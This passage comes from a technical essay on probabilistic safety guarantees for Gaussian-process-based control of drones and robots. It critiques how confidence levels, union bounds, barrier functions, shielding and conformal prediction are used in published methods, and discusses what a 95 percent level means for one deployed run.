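where φ grows as the tolerance shrinks and C depends on the norm bound and the data. This number can be enormous. For a single record with B = 3, R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the settings that gave a multiplier of 6.26 earlier, C is above 20 and the formula already requires billions of functions. Vignola and colleagues, whose method draws its functions from the prior, report that far fewer are enough in practice. A controller that tests its plans on far fewer functions may well be safe, but the theorem then does not supply its 95 percent.

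### A budget for each section of the run

Zimmer and colleagues plan a long experiment in N sections, each with m points. A separate Gaussian process models a safety value, which has to stay above zero. Before each section, the algorithm samples from the joint posterior to estimate the probability that the safety value is positive at all m points together. It accepts the section if this probability exceeds 1 − α. Setting α = δ/N and applying the union bound limits the probability that at least one section is unsafe to δ. The method accounts for correlations between points within a section and adds up probabilities only across sections.

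The inputs here are recent values of signals that the engineer controls, so all m inputs are known before the section starts, and the problem of states that depend on g does not arise. Zimmer and colleagues also suggest an extension in which the inputs include past outputs, with the predicted mean replacing outputs that do not exist yet. The real inputs would then differ from the planned ones, and the joint probability for the planned points would no longer apply to the points that the machine visits.

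The theorem assumes that each of the Gaussian process's intervals contains the safety function's true value with exactly its nominal probability. If the prior is correct, this holds even when the inputs depend on earlier data. But the safety function in the proof is deterministic, and for one fixed function the assumption is generally false, as in the one-number example.

With 250 sections and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α = 0.0002. Zimmer and colleagues planned 250 sections with an α of at least 0.5 in their test on a high-pressure fluid injection system. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of an unsafe section is then at least 125, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The test shows how fast the method learns but provides no evidence for the safety guarantee.

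### Regions around an iterated prediction

Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, put a region around the predicted state at each step. Let q_t be the probability that the state is outside its region at step t. Let s_{t+1} be the probability that g sends at least one point of region t outside region t + 1. Their recursion is

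q_{t+1} ≤ s_{t+1} · (1 − q_t) + q_t

They choose regions large enough to keep this limit below a tolerance, which plays the role of δ.

The paper by Polymenakos and colleagues is inconsistent about whether g is drawn once or anew at each step. In the text, they assume that the dynamics are a sample from a Gaussian process, which means one draw. But their formula for the next state averages the one-step prediction over the distribution of the current state, as if g were new each time. The factor (1 − q_t) is also correct only if g is drawn anew each time. With a single g, knowing that the state is still inside its region gives information about g, so s_{t+1} is no longer the right probability for the next step. Hewing and colleagues list a 2019 work by Polymenakos and colleagues among the analyses that assume independence.

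Removing the factor fixes the recursion, which becomes q_{t+1} ≤ s_{t+1} + q_t. This is a union bound and holds for a single draw. If the original calculation gives a failure probability of 10 percent, the corrected one gives at most 10.5 percent. The mistake has little effect because s_{t+1} covers every point of the region, so it doesn't matter how g influenced the state's position within it.

Their corollary gives only a per-step level, but the recursion's final value also bounds the probability of leaving any region during the run, because the recursion adds up the probabilities of leaving the regions for the first time at each step. With the corrected recursion, regions computed for a 90 percent per-step level therefore contain the whole trajectory with probability at least 89.5 percent, for a single g drawn from the posterior.

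The regions also avoid a separate weakness of moment matching, which replaces each state's distribution with a normal one. Polymenakos and colleagues test a system that moves states between −1 and 1 towards zero and leaves all others unchanged. With an initial variance of 0.6, about 20 percent of runs start outside that range and never move, yet the variance predicted by moment matching shrinks almost to zero. Their regions stay wide enough to include these runs.

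The paper's other experiments are less informative about joint safety. For several simulated controllers with 90 percent regions, Polymenakos and colleagues report the share of individual transitions that broke the bounds, which was at most 9.57 percent. Each run had five transitions, so that rate would mean 9.57 percent of runs were affected if the same runs failed at every transition, or 48 percent if each failure fell in a different run. In a test with a simulated car on a hill, 91.6 percent of 1,000 trajectories stayed within the 90 percent regions. All 1,000 used the same car and the same sequence of commands, so the starting state varied while g stayed fixed. The result is therefore an average over starting states for one function, whereas the theorem's probability is also over the functions that the posterior allows.

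## Noise during deployment and guarantees with two probabilities

Even a drone with a perfect model can crash if a strong enough gust hits it. Some methods assume a hard limit on the disturbances and plan for the worst case, so the only probability in the certificate is δ, the failure level of the learned model. When the disturbances have no useful limit, a few runs will fail however good the training data were, so the certificate needs a second failure level, ε. It then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε over the deployment noise.

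### Converting two levels into one

Let q be the probability that a run fails, given the controller obtained from a particular data set. Different data sets lead to different controllers, so q is random. Under the two-level certificate, q is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A merged certificate limits only the average of q over data sets.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives a single lower bound on the overall probability of a safe run. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 · 0.99, or 94.05 percent. The probability of failure is therefore at most 5.95 percent, even if every run with an unlucky data set fails.

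The multiplication requires the deployment noise to be independent of the training data. If an engineer collects the data in a storm and flies an hour later in the same storm, the chance of a dangerous gust given those data may be well above the 1 percent calculated for ordinary weather.

Converting a merged probability into two separate ones gives a much weaker guarantee. If we know only that 5 percent of runs fail overall, then by Markov's inequality the probability that q is at least one half is at most 0.05/0.5, or 10 percent. This limit would be reached if one data set in ten produced a controller that crashes in half its runs and the other nine produced controllers that never crash. Recovering δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 from a merged figure requires an overall failure rate of at most 0.05 · 0.01, or a merged level of 99.95 percent.

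A merged figure also hides how failures are distributed among controllers. An overall failure rate of 5.95 percent could mean that every controller fails in 5.95 percent of its runs, or that 5.95 percent of controllers fail every time and the rest never do. If the owner flies the same controller 100 times in independent weather, the chance of no crash is 0.2 percent in the first case and 94 percent in the second. The owner may need a stronger motor or calmer weather in the first case, while more training data would help in the second.

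### A barrier function on top of a regression bound

Reed and colleagues, whose error bound for bounded noise assumes a known norm bound, use it to compute a two-level guarantee. Their system follows x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + v_k, where f is unknown and already includes the controller, and the disturbances v_k are independent from step to step. The tool is a stochastic barrier function, a function V of the state that works like a danger score and meets four conditions:

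- V is never negative.
- V is at most η at every starting state.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after one step is at most c above its current value.

The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

1 − (η + cN)

The proof applies Ville's inequality, which also made the regression bounds valid at all data sizes, to the sum V(x_k) + c(N − k), followed until the run ends or becomes unsafe. The second term falls by c at each step, which offsets any expected rise in V, so the sum does not grow on average. It starts at η + cN or less and must reach 1 if the run becomes unsafe, so the probability of becoming unsafe is at most η + cN.

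Since f is unknown, nobody can check the fourth condition directly. Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into small regions and use the regression bound to compute an interval for each region that should contain f. They then look for a V that meets the condition for every value in the interval. The expected value of V also depends on the distribution of the disturbances, so this step requires more knowledge than the regression, which needed only a limit on the noise.

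The inner probability is over the disturbances during N steps, and the outer one is over the noise in the training data. For a simulated pendulum, the results were as follows:

| Regression bound | Stated confidence over the data | Expected rise c per step | Safe for 1 step | Safe for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probabilistic bound | 95 percent | 0.000001 | 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent |
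| New deterministic bound | 100 percent | 0.077 | 92.3 percent | 23 percent |
| Earlier deterministic bound | 100 percent | 0.499 | 49.9 percent | 0 |

Requiring certainty about the model widens the intervals, so the guaranteed probability of safety over ten steps drops from 99.9 to 23 percent. The 23 percent follows from the formula, and Reed and colleagues report the other figures. Results were similar for a linear system with four coordinates, with one-step figures of 99.9, 82.7 and 74.9 percent. With the older probabilistic bounds of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Abbasi-Yadkori, the guarantee fell to zero after three steps on both systems.

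Ten steps is a short horizon, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to N. Over an hour-long run of 360,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 64 percent, even with a c of one in a million.

The 95 percent in the first row is too high because the probabilistic bound holds at one input chosen in advance, while the barrier needs it throughout every region. The pendulum also has two coordinates, each with δ = 0.05, so a union bound gives only 90 percent even at a single input. A uniform bound over a grid of 1,001 points would raise the noise term from 2.7 to about 4.75 times E‖w‖. The barrier might still be valid with this larger term, but the published figures do not include it.

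The kernel is another weak point. These experiments used deep kernels, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before an ordinary kernel is applied. Reed and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that the unknown function's norm is no larger under such a kernel, but they do not prove it. They also suggest training the network on a large data set and using a small subset of the same data for the regression. The kernel then depends on the noise that the outer probability is supposed to be over.

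An engineer could also measure the inner probability by repeating runs. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) run each tested controller setting Q times from the same starting distribution and estimate how often the state is safe. Kernel regression extends these estimates to untested settings, and the algorithm tries a new setting only if the lower edge of the setting's confidence band is at least 1 − ε. For sufficiently smooth systems, testing N settings requires Q to be of order N³, so 100 settings would need something like a million runs each, up to constants and logarithms.

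The ε used by Brogat-Motte and colleagues also expresses a weaker guarantee than the barrier's ε. They define the safety level as the lowest probability, over all instants of the run, of being safe at that instant. Their guarantee therefore applies to each step separately, whereas the barrier formula bounds the probability of being safe at all steps jointly.

### Recovery-based shielding

Goodall applies the two-level form to reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error. Like that of Koller and colleagues, the method assumes a backup controller and a region in which the backup can keep the machine indefinitely. Before each action of the learned controller, a "shield" predicts ellipsoids for that action followed by N steps under the backup. If the ellipsoids stay within the limits and end in the backup's region, the machine takes the action. Otherwise, the backup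 takes over immediately.

Each check has a failure level ε_t, and a union bound adds these levels over the run. With ε_t = 0.0001, the guaranteed safety probability is 98 percent for the 200 steps of a cart-pole task (balancing a pole on a cart) and 90 percent for the 1,000 steps of two longer tasks. These guarantees depend on the learned model being well calibrated, which has probability 1 − δ. After training, the observed safety probability was 100 percent in all ten tasks.

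The caption of the results table gives ε_t as 0.00001, which would make the bounds 99.8 and 99 percent. The printed bounds and the paper's list of settings both match the larger value.

The observed 100 percent is consistent with the bounds but is only weak evidence for them. In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 state coordinates, the shield switched to the backup controller at every step. The robot's safety came from that controller, which is assumed to be safe, so this task did not test the 90 percent calculation. In some tasks, the shielded controller also broke the limits early in training, before the model was well calibrated.

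The calculation as it stands doesn't establish the 98 percent. The shield sizes its ellipsoids with a multiplier of about 3.8, taken from the normal distribution in one dimension. An ellipsoid of that size holds 99.4 percent of the probability in four dimensions and only about 80 percent in eleven, rather than the intended 99.99 percent. The multiplier is still adequate for a single flat limit, such as a maximum angle, at any one time. But a recovery succeeds only if every predicted state stays within every limit. In the cart-pole task, with four limits and the default recovery horizon of 20 steps, a union bound puts the failure probability at no more than about 0.5 percent per check, which adds up to more than 100 percent over 200 checks. The real failure rate is probably far lower, because most predicted states lie well inside the limits.

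The inner level also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Goodall defines ε-safety over disturbances and sensor errors alone, but the ellipsoids come from a distribution that also includes the model's own uncertainty, redrawn at every step. This makes ε_t a merged level, covering both kinds of uncertainty. By Markov's inequality, a merged level of 0.0001 allows up to a 1 percent posterior probability that a check's true failure rate is 1 percent or more. The calibration assumption does not fix this, because the ellipsoids do not use its multiplier β.

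Replacing the ellipsoids with simulation would add another source of randomness. An earlier shield by Bastani and colleagues, which Goodall uses for comparison, simulates K recoveries and accepts the action only if all succeed. K must be about 46,000 for each check to conclude with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, and that 99 percent is a probability over the computer's random numbers.

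### Randomness from the algorithm's own draws

The same counting argument works for functions drawn from a Gaussian process. Suppose an engineer fixes a plan, draws 90 functions from the posterior and finds the plan safe under all of them. If more than 5 percent of the posterior's functions made the plan unsafe, all 90 draws would pass with probability below 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 percent. The engineer can therefore be 99 percent confident that the plan's posterior failure probability is at most 5 percent.

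This kind of reasoning is called the scenario approach. As Vignola and colleagues point out, it does not certify a fixed function that was not drawn from the sampling distribution. To certify such a function, at least one draw has to be close to the true function, which is a much stronger requirement.

The method of Prajapat and colleagues that tests plans on posterior draws meets this requirement with a failure level δ split in two. One half covers the training noise, which could make the confidence band wrong. The other half covers the risk that none of the N drawn functions comes within a tolerance τ of the true function everywhere. The formula given earlier for the number of draws approximates the exact condition

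N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − p), with p = exp(−(C + φ(τ)))

The value p is a lower bound on the probability that a single draw is close enough. The probability that none of the N draws is close enough is therefore at most (1 − p)^N, and setting this bound equal to δ/2 gives the formula.

The limit p has two factors. The first, exp(−φ(τ)), is the probability that a draw from the prior stays within τ of the prior mean everywhere. A draw from the posterior stays within τ of the posterior mean μ with at least this probability. The second factor accounts for the distance between μ and the true function g. The probability that a posterior draw stays within τ of g is lower than the probability that it stays within τ of μ by a factor of at most exp(‖g − μ‖²/2), where the norm is that of the posterior kernel's RKHS. C is an upper limit on the exponent, and it relies on the confidence band, so the training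 noise needs its own half of δ.

This is why g does not have to follow the sampling distribution. It can be very unlikely under the posterior, as long as its distance from the mean has a known finite bound. The draws have infinite norm, but this does not affect the argument, which only requires one of them to pass near g.

In the one-number example with θ = 3 and y = 3, where the credible interval misses θ, the posterior mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. A draw lands within 0.1 of the mean with probability 11.2 percent. The squared norm of the distance from the mean to θ is 1.5²/0.5 = 4.5, so the formula multiplies this probability by exp(−2.25), which gives 1.19 percent. The exact probability of landing within 0.1 of θ is 1.20 percent. With δ = 0.05, 310 draws are enough.

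But that calculation used the true θ. An engineer who knows only that B = 3 must use the general formula for C, which gives 18.1 instead of 2.25 and raises the required number to about 2.4 billion.

When the training noise has a hard limit, C holds with certainty, and all of δ is the allowed probability that no draw is close. A simulated pendulum experiment had such a limit and set δ = 0.001. Seventy draws were enough, which implies that each draw had at least a 9.4 percent chance of being close. With 140 draws, δ would fall to one in a million. The 99.9 percent in this experiment is therefore a probability over the random seed, and the rest of the guarantee depends on the norm bound and the noise limit. Prajapat and colleagues estimated the probability of a close draw by simulation, and δ does not account for the error in that estimate.

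During a run, the controller discards any function whose predictions differ too much from what the machine does. The rule never removes a function within τ of the truth. If no functions are left, the engineer knows that the draws were unlucky, the data were misleading, or an assumption was false.

For the prior draws that Vignola and colleagues use, the formula has the same structure, with B²/2 in place of C and the exponent multiplied by the number of state coordinates. In the one-number example with B = 3 and δ = 0.05 for the draws alone, it gives about 3,400 draws for a tolerance of 0.1. The posterior requires 2.4 billion because C must be large enough to cover the uncertainty about where θ lies. The prior's advantage disappears quickly in higher dimensions, since each further coordinate multiplies the number of draws by at least exp(4.5), or about 90.

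The guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2δ because the algorithm clips the drawn functions to the current confidence band after each trial, and a wrong band could move the one good draw away from the truth. Vignola and colleagues note that safety does not require clipping. Without clipping, the guarantee would hold with probability 1 − δ over the draws alone, but the safety constraint would stay as cautious as it was before the first trial. If the algorithm drew new functions from the posterior before every trial, it would have to divide δ among the trials.

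This guarantee averages over deployment noise. A controller counts as safe if its expected total cost over a run is at most a limit d, so individual runs may exceed d. The designer can turn this into a bound on a probability by assigning a cost of 1 to every unsafe step. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most d, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a run has any unsafe step is also at most d. Setting d = 0.01 therefore gives ε = 0.01.

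Such a strict limit requires very accurate draws. To allow for the difference between the closest draw and the true function, the algorithm tightens the cost limit by τ √m T² C_max/σ, where m is the number of coordinates, T the number of steps, C_max the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For one coordinate, 100 steps, unit cost and unit noise, this is 10,000 τ. To keep it to half of d = 0.01, τ must be 0.0000005, and even the one-number example then needs about 680 million draws.

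With other costs, a limit on the average constrains individual runs less. A test with a remote-controlled car used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, and its cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Limiting the average to one joule would permit a 100-joule crash in one run out of a hundred.

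## What a 95 percent level says about a single deployed run

Once an engineer has recorded the data, computed the band and installed the controller on one drone, only the gusts and sensor errors of the coming flight are still undetermined. The drone's dynamics were fixed all along, and the training noise became fixed when the data were recorded. Any random functions the method drew before take-off are fixed too.

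The flight therefore has a physical chance of failure, q, which depends on the weather, the drone and the controller. If the band is correct, a certificate with a separate 1 percent level for deployment noise guarantees that q is at most 1 percent. If the band is wrong, q might be 0.1 percent or 60 percent. The 95 percent concerns whether the band is correct, which is already settled, although nobody knows the answer.

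### The level after the data are in

Neyman (1937) addressed this situation in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, which set out the theory of confidence intervals. His statistician performs an experiment, calculates two limits and states that the unknown constant lies between them. Someone who always does this with a 99 percent method will be right in about 99 percent of cases. Neyman then supposes that the sample has been drawn and the limits are 1 and 2. He asks whether the probability that the constant lies between 1 and 2 is now 99 percent, and answers "obviously in the negative". The constant either lies there or does not, so the only possible probabilities are one and zero.

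He compares the statistician to a casino owner, who knows what share of games the bank wins in the long run. Seeing where the roulette ball stopped does not help the owner guess how the gamblers bet.

Under the frequentist reading, the drone's band either contains the true dynamics or does not, and 95 percent describes the method that produced it. The long run need not consist of the same experiment repeated. Neyman remarks that even if a statistician faces a thousand different estimation problems, the share of correct statements still approaches the stated level. A regulator who receives bands for a thousand unrelated machines, each learned from its own data, can expect at least about 950 of them to be correct, if the assumptions behind them hold. The owner of one drone cannot infer from this whether that drone's band is correct. In a later paper, Neyman wrote that the user decides to behave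 as if the interval were correct, and that this decision involves no belief about the constant being estimated.

Under the Bayesian reading, 95 percent applies to this particular band as a degree of belief given these data, and that belief is only as reliable as the prior. In the one-number example, the interval y ± 1.96 had a credibility of only 48 percent at y = 4. If the prior variance were 4 instead of 1, the credibility of the same interval would be 90 percent.

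### Data that show whether an interval is right

Many people who use confidence intervals read the level as the probability that the interval in front of them is correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the fundamental confidence fallacy and quote examples from well-known advocates of the method. In their simplest counterexample, a procedure takes two readings and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It is right half the time, which makes it a valid 50 percent procedure, yet anyone who looks at the result knows whether it is right. A twenty-sided die gives a 95 percent version, which reports the empty interval if the die shows a one and the whole line otherwise.

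Nobody would use such a method, but less artificial intervals can have the same defect. In the main example of Morey and colleagues, a 10-metre submarine is lost, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along the hull. Two air bubbles rise from independent random points along the hull, and the rescuers have to locate the hatch from them. Let x̄ be the midpoint between the bubbles and d the distance between them. Morey and colleagues work with 50 percent intervals, one of which is x̄ ± d/2. The corresponding 95 percent interval is

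x̄ ± 9.5 d

This interval has the same form as the standard t interval for two readings, and it contains the hatch in exactly 95 percent of repetitions. But the rescuers can also see d, the distance between the bubbles. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, so it lies within 5 − d/2 metres of the midpoint. Among bubble pairs with the same d, every offset between the hatch and the midpoint in that range is equally common.

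| Distance between bubbles | Half-width of the interval | Largest possible offset of the hatch | Share of such cases in which the interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.475 m | 4.975 m | 9.5 percent |
| 20 cm | 1.9 m | 4.9 m | 39 percent |
| 50 cm | 4.75 m | 4.75 m | 100 percent |
| 2 m | 19 m | 4 m | 100 percent |

When two bubbles are at least 50 cm apart, as about 90 percent of pairs are, the interval is certain to be right. All the failures occur in the other 10 percent, where the intervals are narrowest and look the most precise but are right a little less than half the time.

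A better interval takes the central 95 percent of the possible positions. This gives x̄ ± 0.95(5 − d/2), which contains the hatch in 95 percent of cases at every d. It is also the Bayesian interval for a prior that treats all hatch positions as equally likely. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals – A commentary* (2017) raises the possibility that the distinction between the two kinds of interval makes little practical difference. That is fair when the prior carries almost no information and the user has chosen a sensible interval, but in Gaussian-process control the kernel has to supply information about unmeasured inputs.

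The data can also show that a band for an unknown function is certain to be correct if the norm bound holds. With a norm bound of 3, the standard frequentist band in the one-number example is y/2 ± 3.95. If the reading lies between −1.9 and 1.9, this band includes every value from −3 to 3, which are all the values the norm bound allows. The same is true of whole functions at inputs far from all the records. There the posterior mean is close to zero and the half-width is β times the prior standard deviation, while the function is at most B times that standard deviation in absolute value. Since β is larger than B, the band can fail only where the records have moved the mean or narrowed the band.

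### Which cases to count

At d = 5 cm, both 95 percent and 9.5 percent are correct long-run frequencies for the submarine interval. The first is taken over all pairs of bubbles and the second over only pairs 5 cm apart. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. A drone's certificate likewise belongs to several groups, such as all certificates from the same software, those based on fewer than 50 records, and those whose data came from calm days. The share of correct bands may differ from group to group.

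The share of approvals that are wrong depends on which machines are tested, and the 95 percent level gives no information about that. Suppose a regulator approves a machine only if the lower end of a 95 percent interval for its braking force is above a limit, and the true forces of 1,000 machines are all just below that limit. About 25 machines pass because noise makes their brakes look stronger than they are, and all 25 approvals are wrong. The intervals still have 95 percent coverage, since only about 50 of the 1,000 miss the true force. If most machines instead brake far better than required, nearly all approvals are right.

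Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that non-frequentist accounts of probability face their own versions of the reference class problem if they put real constraints on what people should believe. In a Gaussian-process posterior, conditioning on the records settles how to use those records, but not how to choose the prior. An engineer who bases the length scale on earlier drones must decide whether to include all of them or only those with the same propellers, and the credibility of the band depends on that choice.

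### One model for a fleet, or a thousand

Suppose one manufacturer equips 1,000 identical drones with a single learned model whose band has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Another equips 1,000 identical drones with separate models, each trained on independent data and each with the same 5 percent chance of a wrong band. The expected number of drones with a wrong band is 50 in both fleets.

| Fleet | Expected number of bad bands | Possible or typical result | Chance of at least one bad band |
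|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 50 | 0 with probability 95 percent, 1,000 with probability 5 percent | 5 percent |
| A thousand separate models | 50 | between 37 and 63 in about 95 percent of cases | practically 100 percent |

A bad band removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. An insurer of the second fleet can plan for about 50 drones without a valid guarantee. In the first fleet, every drone probably has a valid guarantee, but there is a 5 percent chance that all the drones have the same defect, and they may then fail in the same place. Pooling all the data from the second fleet into one model would give a much narrower band, but would bring back the risk of an error shared by every drone.

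The figures for the separate models assume frequentist coverage of exactly 95 percent. Credible intervals at the 95 percent level can have different coverage, because identical drones share the same unknown dynamics even if their data are independent. In the one-number example with θ = 3, about 590 of 1,000 separately computed credible intervals would not contain θ.

Repeated flights with the same model also do not test the 95 percent. A thousand such flights sample the deployment noise a thousand times but the training noise only once. If the flights are independent and under the same conditions, and none fails, the manufacturer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that this controller's q is below 0.3 percent. That bound may be more useful to the owner than the original certificate, but it does not measure how often the learning method produces a bad band.

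To test the method, the tester must repeat the training. If 59 independent data sets all gave correct bands, the tester could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. But the tester must know the true function to tell whether a band is correct. This is why Fiedler and colleagues ran their 10,000 repetitions per function on a computer, with functions they had generated.

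### What a flight can reveal

Although a flight cannot test the method, it can provide evidence about this particular band. Each recorded transition gives a new value y of the unknown function plus noise, and the engineer can compare it with the prediction μ. If the band is correct and the noise never exceeds E, then

|y − μ| ≤ βσ + E

A single transition outside this range proves that the band or the noise limit is wrong. Normally distributed noise has no limit, so the engineer has to allow for rare large values. For example, the half-width βσ might be 0.62 at some state, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Over a flight of 100 steps, a margin of 3.9 standard deviations, or 0.39, keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 1 percent. A difference of more than 1.01 between the measured and predicted values at that state is then strong evidence against the certificate.

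The alarm does not show which assumption failed. The norm bound may be too low, the length scale may be too long, the noise may have heavier tails than expected, or a damaged propeller may have changed the dynamics since training. The alarm can also come too late, since the first transition outside the band may be the one that crashes the drone into a wall.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let the controller react earlier. They learn an unknown acceleration with a Gaussian process and take the ordinary 95 percent interval at each state, with a multiplier of 1.96. From these intervals they compute a set of safe states and a backup controller that should keep the drone inside it. This can take seconds or minutes. Between computations, the controller uses each new measurement to update the posterior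 and calculates the probability that the true acceleration at the current state lies in the old interval:

λ = Φ(1.96 − m) − Φ(−1.96 − m)

Here m is how far the posterior mean has moved since the interval was computed, in posterior standard deviations. The formula keeps the standard deviation fixed, as Fisac and colleagues did in their flights. λ is 95 percent when m = 0, 83 percent when m = 1, and 48 percent when m = 2. When λ drops below a chosen threshold, the backup controller takes over, even if the drone is well inside the computed safe set.

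In one test, a quadrotor recomputed its intervals after 10 seconds of flight. The new safe set was too large because it was based on so little data. The drone soon measured accelerations near the edge of the intervals, and the backup controller repeatedly kept it from descending. After 20 seconds of data, a third computation gave a smaller safe set, and the drone could follow its course again without further interventions of this kind. Both sets of learned intervals had a nominal level of 95 percent. Recomputing the posterior always produces intervals with that nominal level, however badly the previous ones performed, because the calculation assumes that the prior is correct.

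In another test, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan about 45 seconds into a flight. The fan stood on the floor, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The controller used a fixed range of ±2 m/s² for the unknown acceleration, which had been ample before the fan started. With the check on λ, the controller detected the discrepancy and kept the drone away from the disturbed air. Without it, the drone hit the floor several times. The comparison shows that such a check can prevent a crash, but it is too small to show how often it would. The fan also changed the dynamics themselves, and no failure level for the original data covers such a change.

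The guarantee behind the check is local. At the current state, the backup controller maintains or increases the computed safety margin with probability at least λ, but this probability does not cover the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues also describe a global version, which needs the probability that the intervals are correct everywhere on a boundary around the danger zone. They report that numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, and they used the local version in their flights.

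A safe flight is much weaker evidence than an alarm. Suppose an engineer believes with probability 95 percent that the band is correct, and that a wrong band would still allow a safe flight 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, one safe flight raises the 95 percent to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 · 0.9) = 95.5 percent

A hundred safe flights would raise the engineer's belief that the band is correct from 95 percent to near certainty, but only if a wrong band had an independent 10 percent chance of making each flight unsafe. If the drone always flies the same route and the band is wrong only elsewhere, the error doesn't affect whether the flights are safe, so the engineer's belief should stay at 95 percent.

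The kernel determines how quickly a measurement's effect fades with distance. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.2 and no other data, an exact measurement reduces the standard deviation by 20 percent at a distance of 0.2 and by less than 0.01 percent at a distance of 0.6. A flight at low speed therefore supports the model at low speed, but it provides almost no evidence about drag at full speed unless the engineer has another reason to connect the two.

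### Limiting the share of unsafe trials

An engineer can count failures and become more cautious when there are too many, instead of asking whether the band is correct. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) does this for controller tuning and similar problems by applying online conformal prediction to the multiplier in SafeOpt. Online conformal prediction is a family of methods that widen or narrow prediction intervals in response to past errors, so that the long-run error rate stays near a target.

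The user chooses the number of trials T and the largest acceptable share α of unsafe ones, and supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe. The algorithm keeps a running score v. After each trial it updates

v ← v + η (u − a)

where u is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is a target slightly stricter than α:

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − v₁)/η) / (T − 1)

with v₁ for the starting score, which must be below 1. The score determines the next multiplier. For v between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses the β for which a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability v. A score of 0 or less gives β = 0, and a score of 1 or more gives an infinite β, which leaves only the settings known to be safe from the start.

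Zhang and colleagues used T = 50, α = 0.3 and η = 2 in a simulation. With those values and a starting score of 0, a is about 0.276. The first trial uses β = 0, so the algorithm relies on the posterior mean with no safety margin. If that trial is unsafe, v rises to 1.45 and the algorithm has to return to a known safe setting. After that safe trial, v is 0.90, which allows new settings again, with a multiplier of 1.6.

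An unsafe trial can happen only while v is below 1, so v can never rise above 1 + η(1 − a). Since v counts the unsafe trials and subtracts an allowance for each trial, this ceiling limits the number of unsafe trials to αT, or 15 in the example. The limit does not depend on a kernel, norm bound or noise distribution, provided that the algorithm learns after each trial whether that trial was safe. A wrong Gaussian process can make the search inefficient, but the limit still holds. In the simulation, where the length scale was three times too long, SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials was above 30 percent for a substantial part of the run, although it aims for none. The new method stayed within its limit.

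When the safety readings are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading exceeds a margin. For 25 trials, normal noise and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The share of unsafe trials then stays within α with probability at least 90 percent, and this probability is over the noise in the safety readings. The published proof omits the case where a known safe setting gives a reading below the margin. Such false alarms only make the algorithm more cautious, so the guarantee still holds.

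SafeOpt's Gaussian-process certificate guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, no trial is unsafe. The conformal guarantee allows some unsafe trials and limits how many, without indicating which. In another of their tests, Zhang and colleagues recommend films and count a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe, so a few failures do little harm. With a drone, the same guarantee at α = 0.3 would permit 15 crashes in 50 flights.

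A smaller α does not remove the difficulty. The theorem is stated for every α above zero, but an α below 1/T allows no unsafe trials. No method can guarantee that without assumptions about the function, unless it tries only settings already known to be safe. LoSBO can guarantee zero unsafe trials because its user supplies a limit on the function's slope.

Applying the rule to the time steps of a single flight would also be a problem, because a drone cannot jump back to a known safe position at the next time step the way a controller-tuning algorithm can return to a known safe setting for the next trial. Even if the rule worked, a drone that spent at most 5 percent of its time outside its corridor could still hit a wall during that time.
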